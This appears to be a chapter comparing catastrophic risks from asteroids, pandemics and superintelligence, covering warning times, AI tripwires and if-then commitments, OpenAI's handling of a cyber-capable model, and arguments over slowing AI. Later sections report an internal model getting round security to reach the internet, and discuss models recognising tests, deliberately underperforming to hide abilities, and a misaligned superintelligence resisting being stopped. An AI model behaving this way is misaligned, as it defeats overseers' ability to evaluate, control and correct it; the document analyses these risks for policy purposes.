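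### If the figure for AI is wrong by a factor of ten

The table shows how the risk from AI would compare with Ord's other estimates if his 1 in 10 were ten times too high. It repeats the comparison for the superforecasters' 0.38%, which covers only extinction and so leaves out part of the danger.

| Chance of catastrophe from AI | Compared with asteroids | Compared with natural pandemics | Compared with engineered pandemics |
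|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (Ord) | 100,000 times | 1,000 times | 3 times |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 times | 100 times | About a third |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 3,800 times | 38 times | About a ninth |
| 0.038% | 380 times | About 4 times | About a ninetieth |

In every row, AI is far more likely than an asteroid to cause a permanent catastrophe. It is also more likely to do so than a natural pandemic, though in the last row the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. If the AI estimate falls by a factor of ten, AI is no longer a more likely cause than an engineered pandemic. So the claim that superintelligence is a greater risk than asteroids is fairly secure, but the claim that it is the greatest risk depends on one uncertain estimate being nearly right.

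The result is similar for catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. If AI progress is rapid, the 2026 panel's median estimates are a 10% chance of such a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. Dividing the AI figure by ten, with the risk from other causes unchanged, would cut AI's share of the total risk from about two-thirds to about one-sixth.

The 10% estimate could also be too low. Multiplying it by ten would give 100%, which isn't a useful answer, but multiplying the odds by ten works. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and ten times that is 10 to 9, or about 53%. The dangers would still rank in the same order as in Ord's list, but if superintelligence were certain to arrive, building it would be more likely than not to end in catastrophe.

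The estimates could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. If superintelligence is impossible, or if intelligence never brings control, the chance of losing control of the future to it is close to zero and does not exceed the chance of an asteroid impact. A few of the tournament's participants put extinction by AI at about one in a million or less, which is as low as Ord's figure for asteroids. Someone who dismisses the danger on those grounds has to be about 99.999% sure that the argument for it fails somewhere.

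## How much warning each event gives and what can prevent it

Governments need to know how much warning they would get of each event and what they could do with it, even if everyone agrees on how likely each one is. Astronomers can sometimes predict an asteroid impact decades ahead, but doctors usually notice a pandemic weeks after it has started. Nobody knows how much warning superintelligence would give.

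### Asteroids

Astronomers believe they have found every near-Earth asteroid as large as the one that hit Chicxulub, and they have found about 95% of those over 1 kilometre across. Smaller ones are harder to find. About 25,000 are probably more than 140 metres across, large enough to devastate a region, and by 2025 surveys had found a little under half of them. Comets can arrive with much less notice because they come from the outer Solar System. One that astronomers discovered in January 2013 passed within 140,000 kilometres of Mars 21 months later.

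The asteroid 2024 YR4 tested the warning system. A telescope in Chile detected it on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth. It is about 60 metres across, so it could destroy a city but not a civilisation. By late January its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 was above 1%. The chance rose to 3.1% on 18 February, then fell below 0.01% within a week.

The estimated chance of an asteroid impact can rise and then fall to almost nothing without anyone having made a mistake. As a simplified example, suppose an asteroid could cross the Earth's path anywhere along a line 1.2 million kilometres long. The Earth covers about 12,700 kilometres of that line, so the chance of impact is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If the line then shrinks until the Earth is no longer on it, the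 chance drops to almost nothing. More observations eventually push the estimate close to 0% or 100%, but discussion has not done this for estimates of the risk from AI.

The 1% figure also triggered a response that space agencies and astronomers had agreed in advance, so nobody had to debate whether 1% was high enough to act on while the number was rising. At that level, an international network issues a formal warning, and for asteroids over about 50 metres, a second group begins to consider space missions.

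Until 2022 nobody had tried to deflect an asteroid. On 26 September that year NASA's DART spacecraft, which weighed a little under 600 kilograms, hit Dimorphos, a body about 160 metres across that orbits a larger asteroid. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of nearly 12 hours by about 33 minutes. Debris flying off the surface gave Dimorphos an extra push, so the effect was several times greater than the spacecraft's momentum alone would have produced.

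How well deflection works depends mostly on the warning time. A rough rule for the distance an asteroid shifts along its orbit is

shift ≈ 3 × change in speed × time

Changing an asteroid's speed by 1 centimetre per second ten years before impact moves it about 9,500 kilometres, which is more than the Earth's radius. The same change one year before impact moves it only 950 kilometres. A 10-kilometre asteroid has about 250,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so a spacecraft like DART would barely affect it. DART showed that people can deflect small asteroids, but not that they can yet deflect one large enough to be a threshold event.

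### Pandemics

Disease surveillance starts when doctors and laboratories report certain infections and unusual clusters of illness to health officials. Under international rules, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak might be an international emergency. Software also searches news reports for signs of outbreaks, and laboratories test sewage for genetic traces of pathogens, which can reveal infections in people who haven't seen a doctor.

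The virus that causes COVID-19 probably first infected people in about November 2019. Doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia in the last week of December, and the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of it on 31 December. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, officials confirmed on 20 January that it spread between people, and the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. Detection therefore took roughly six weeks, and the emergency declaration took another month.

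If infections double every five days, an outbreak grows about 340-fold in six weeks but only 18-fold in three. Detecting the outbreak after three weeks instead of six would have left investigators with one about one-eighteenth the size.

Late action can still save many people. Sen Pei and colleagues at Columbia University estimated in 2020 that imposing the same restrictions a week earlier would have prevented about half of US COVID-19 deaths up to early May. Countries began using vaccines within a year of the publication of the virus's genome, and by one estimate the vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year. In 2003 health workers ended the outbreak of SARS, a related disease, after about 8,000 cases, largely because most patients became infectious only once they were visibly ill.

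Any system that detects outbreaks from sick people would miss a pathogen that spread widely before causing symptoms until it was already widespread. Routinely sequencing all the genetic material in sewage, which few places do yet, might still catch it, because an unfamiliar sequence whose quantity kept doubling would stand out.

### What is different about superintelligence

| | Large asteroid | Pandemic | Superintelligence |
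|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Nature | Nature, accident or attack | People who choose to build it |
| Likely warning | Years or decades | Weeks after it starts | Unknown |
| Main remedy | Deflection | Isolation, treatment, vaccines | Declining to build it, or making it safe first |
| Reaction to the remedy | None | Evolution | Possibly planned resistance |
| People who want it to happen | Practically none | Very few | Many, because they expect it to go well |

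A misaligned superintelligence might anticipate what people would do to stop it and prevent them from doing it. An asteroid can't respond to being detected, and a virus can evolve to escape a vaccine but can't anticipate the next one. Rendall and colleagues think that the only chance to stop such a system would come before it reached superintelligence. If they are right, a warning system that detects a problem after it has begun, as disease surveillance does, would be too late. They add that humans and a powerful AI could each fear that the other was about to act, so both might have a reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

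The people building advanced AI also expect it to do enormous good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI's first reason for building the technology despite the risks was that it expected it to lead to a much better world.

### Warning tripwires

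In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, tried to work out which AI capabilities should trigger protective measures. Companies had already published lists of such capabilities but had explained little about how they chose them. Karnofsky proposed that a good warning tripwire should meet five criteria:

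1. A plausible account exists of how a model with the capability would endanger society if its makers released it widely without safeguards.
2. The safeguards may be difficult. If they are cheap and quick, developers should simply adopt them now.
3. Without them, the damage could be very high. He looked for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
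4. The description is precise enough to guide the design of tests.
5. The capability might appear fairly soon.

One of his six examples is an AI that could advise someone with a college education but no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Few people have that expertise now, and fewer still want to use it this way. Such an AI would remove the protection that comes from the scarcity of experts.

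The tripwire is the "if" in an "if-then commitment". If a model has the capability, its developer must delay release or further development until specified safeguards are in place. In this example, the safeguards would have to reliably prevent users from getting the dangerous help and prevent thieves from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. By committing in advance, a company avoids having to decide how cautious to be just when a valuable product is ready.

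Karnofsky also proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice. For example, amateurs might attempt a safe laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon, some with the AI's help and some without. Developers could use cheaper tests of the skills that task requires, since a model that failed those should fail the limit eval too. But if a model passed the limit eval, no practical test could show that it was safe, so he thought developers should assume it might have the capability.

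He called all this a sketch, and he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His criteria also effectively exclude superintelligence, because they cover damage far below that of a threshold event and mostly abilities that some humans already have. Of his six tripwires, the closest to superintelligence is AI that can do all the work of a leading company's research teams at similar cost, or that greatly speeds up AI progress compared with 2022 to 2024. This could start an intelligence explosion, so it would be a sign that superintelligence might be near.

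### What happened when GPT-6 Astra reached a tripwire

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains commitments of this kind. When a model reaches the "High" level in a dangerous field, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have them during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

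On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development, and promised to slow the work until safeguards were ready. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks.

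OpenAI reported on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also isolated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring, which used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

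The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It began releasing the model two days later, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

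The tripwire did change what OpenAI did, and the change involved a real sacrifice, which is more than sceptics of voluntary commitments might have expected. But it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the tripwire, because the two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI had also already trained a model with those abilities when it found out that Astra might be Critical, so it had no warning before reaching the threshold.

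OpenAI itself decided whether its model had crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its rules as its models approached the limits in them. The changes may have made the rules stricter, since the old ones had missed some dangers during training. But a commitment is less reliable if the company that made it can revise it once it becomes restrictive.

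Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that used tricks to get round its training, compared with 59% for the previous model. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Other safeguards would still have to fail before that person could do harm. Later in September, another internal model got round OpenAI's security and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports.

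### Whether the levels could mark the approach of superintelligence

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Once a model gets a perfect score, the test can't measure how far its ability exceeds what was tested. OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then asked it to attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded.

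Developers can replace a test that has become too easy, but this gets harder as models improve, because people have to be able to set the harder problem and check the answer. Software attacks are easier to check than most abilities, since an attack either works or doesn't. Measuring whether a model was better at political strategy than any human would be much harder, and that skill might matter more for taking control.

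Test results are also harder to interpret when a model can recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI put models in situations where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task. The previous model attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra may have been much better behaved, or it may have recognised the test, as advanced models often can.

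A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. Karnofsky reasons that a model which fails an easy task must lack the harder skill, but this holds only if the model is trying. Developers can partly guard against deliberate failure by training the model to do its best on the task or by inspecting its internal activity, but neither method is certain to work on a system that understands them.

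Capability levels could show that AI was getting closer to superintelligence, but not how far away superintelligence was. Astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to predict the date of an impact, whereas a warning tripwire would only give people a reason to slow AI development and investigate. There might be no warning at all if people passed a point of no return without noticing.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligent systems could exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each new threshold. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Altman's view that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew. The proposal depends on measuring abilities above the human level, where the tests are weakest.

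### Choice cuts both ways

Unlike an asteroid, a superintelligence would exist only if people built it, so they can choose not to. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that humanity should refuse to build systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He would still allow AI with one or two of these properties, which he calls "Tool AI". He thinks it could provide most of the benefits, including new medicines.

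Aguirre would enforce this with legal limits on the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could require them to build the limits into the hardware. He would also make developers liable for harm caused by the most dangerous systems.

His proposal is more practical than a general ban on dangerous research, because chip factories are few, expensive and easy to find. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better software will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Limits on computing power might therefore work for years or decades, but they would have to become steadily stricter.

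People can choose whether to build superintelligence, and many have reasons to want it. Companies want the profits, governments want the military power, and patients want the cures. An international effort to deflect an asteroid might have to overcome indifference or arguments about cost, but an effort to stop superintelligence would also face an industry that has invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI.

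### The race argument

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would carry three dangers. At most one side could win, and it might not be the United States. The race could also cause a war, and both sides could lose control of what they built.

War could start because each side overestimates its own strength. Countries can count each other's missiles by satellite, but AI capability is hard to measure. A country might also attack first if it feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either side would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless, but they think the risk would grow if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

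A race makes loss of control more likely because safety work takes time and a careful developer may fall behind. The least cautious developer can also decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their system was safe, the chance that at least one would launch it is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

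The main argument for racing is that a country with a clear lead can use some of it to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case for the United States in 2024. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes China would not attack beforehand, that it would accept American terms afterwards, and that the American government would use its lead for safety. The lead also looks small. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so even a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it.

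Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they note that the United States has allowed some advanced chips to be sold to China, which a country fully committed to a race would be unlikely to do. Talk of a race could still start one. Their evidence is mostly public, and a secret programme might look the same from outside, so it gives more reason to be cautious about the claim that China is racing than to be confident that the claim is false.

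Much of the present race is between American companies, and the US government could slow them by law without a treaty. For the international race, Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its bombs. Rival countries would likewise not want each other to lose control of a misaligned superintelligence.

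### Calls to prohibit or slow it

The 2023 Statement on AI Risk said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre helped found, published a stronger Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and political figures as far apart as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon.

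The ban would end once both conditions were met, but they may be hard to meet. Scientists might need to study systems close to superintelligence before they could agree that one is safe, and the statement is too short to cover who would allow such research or judge when scientists had reached a consensus.

The companies began asking for a slower pace in 2026. Amodei wrote in September that progress had to slow enough for safety work to keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also started a trial of a 14-day wait before using a new leading model to improve later ones. Amodei wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, outside testing, and resident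 inspectors, and to let officials block dangerous models.

The wait is meant to keep an intelligence explosion from accelerating out of control. If one cycle of the research loop takes three months, a 14-day wait makes it about 15% longer, and a 90-day wait nearly doubles it. A fixed wait also sets a minimum length for each cycle, which in Ord's analysis rules out infinite growth but not very fast growth. If the rest of the cycle took no time, a 60-day wait would still allow six generations a year, and capability would grow 64-fold if each generation doubled it. In practice, the wait would slow progress less than these figures suggest, since older models could continue the research in the meantime.

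Neither company proposes to stop. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei considers a halt hard to achieve and undesirable, and Altman says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Anthropic released two new leading models in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic also continued smaller-scale research during the delay.

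### The case against slowing

Some people oppose a slowdown because they doubt the danger. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw no real cause for concern in Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI and expected progress simply to continue, perhaps faster. He may be right about the evidence so far, since no measurement has shown an intelligence explosion, but a waiting period works only if it is in force before an explosion begins.

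Others object to the people who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't trust Amodei to set the limits when his company is winning that competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei worries about aligning machines but not the officials who could switch them off. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write rules that keep small ones out. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would reduce that problem, but not the danger of giving a government control over such a powerful technology.

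The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Amodei from the other side. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, and that its hope of moving competitors towards better safety isn't worth much if its own standards are far too low.

Competition could also prevent or end a slowdown. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the industry's incentives could make one unlikely. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) suggests it could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. If only the careful developers slow down, the careless ones gain ground, and Amodei warns that refusing to build the technology could leave it to authoritarian governments. This is a strong objection to one company or country stopping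 alone for long, but a much weaker one to a law that binds every American developer for a few months, because the United States could delay somewhat and still lead.

If advanced AI would cure diseases, more people would die of them if it were delayed. A delay of a few months could still be justified if it were used for safety research, but it would achieve nothing if it were spent waiting for a competitor to catch up.
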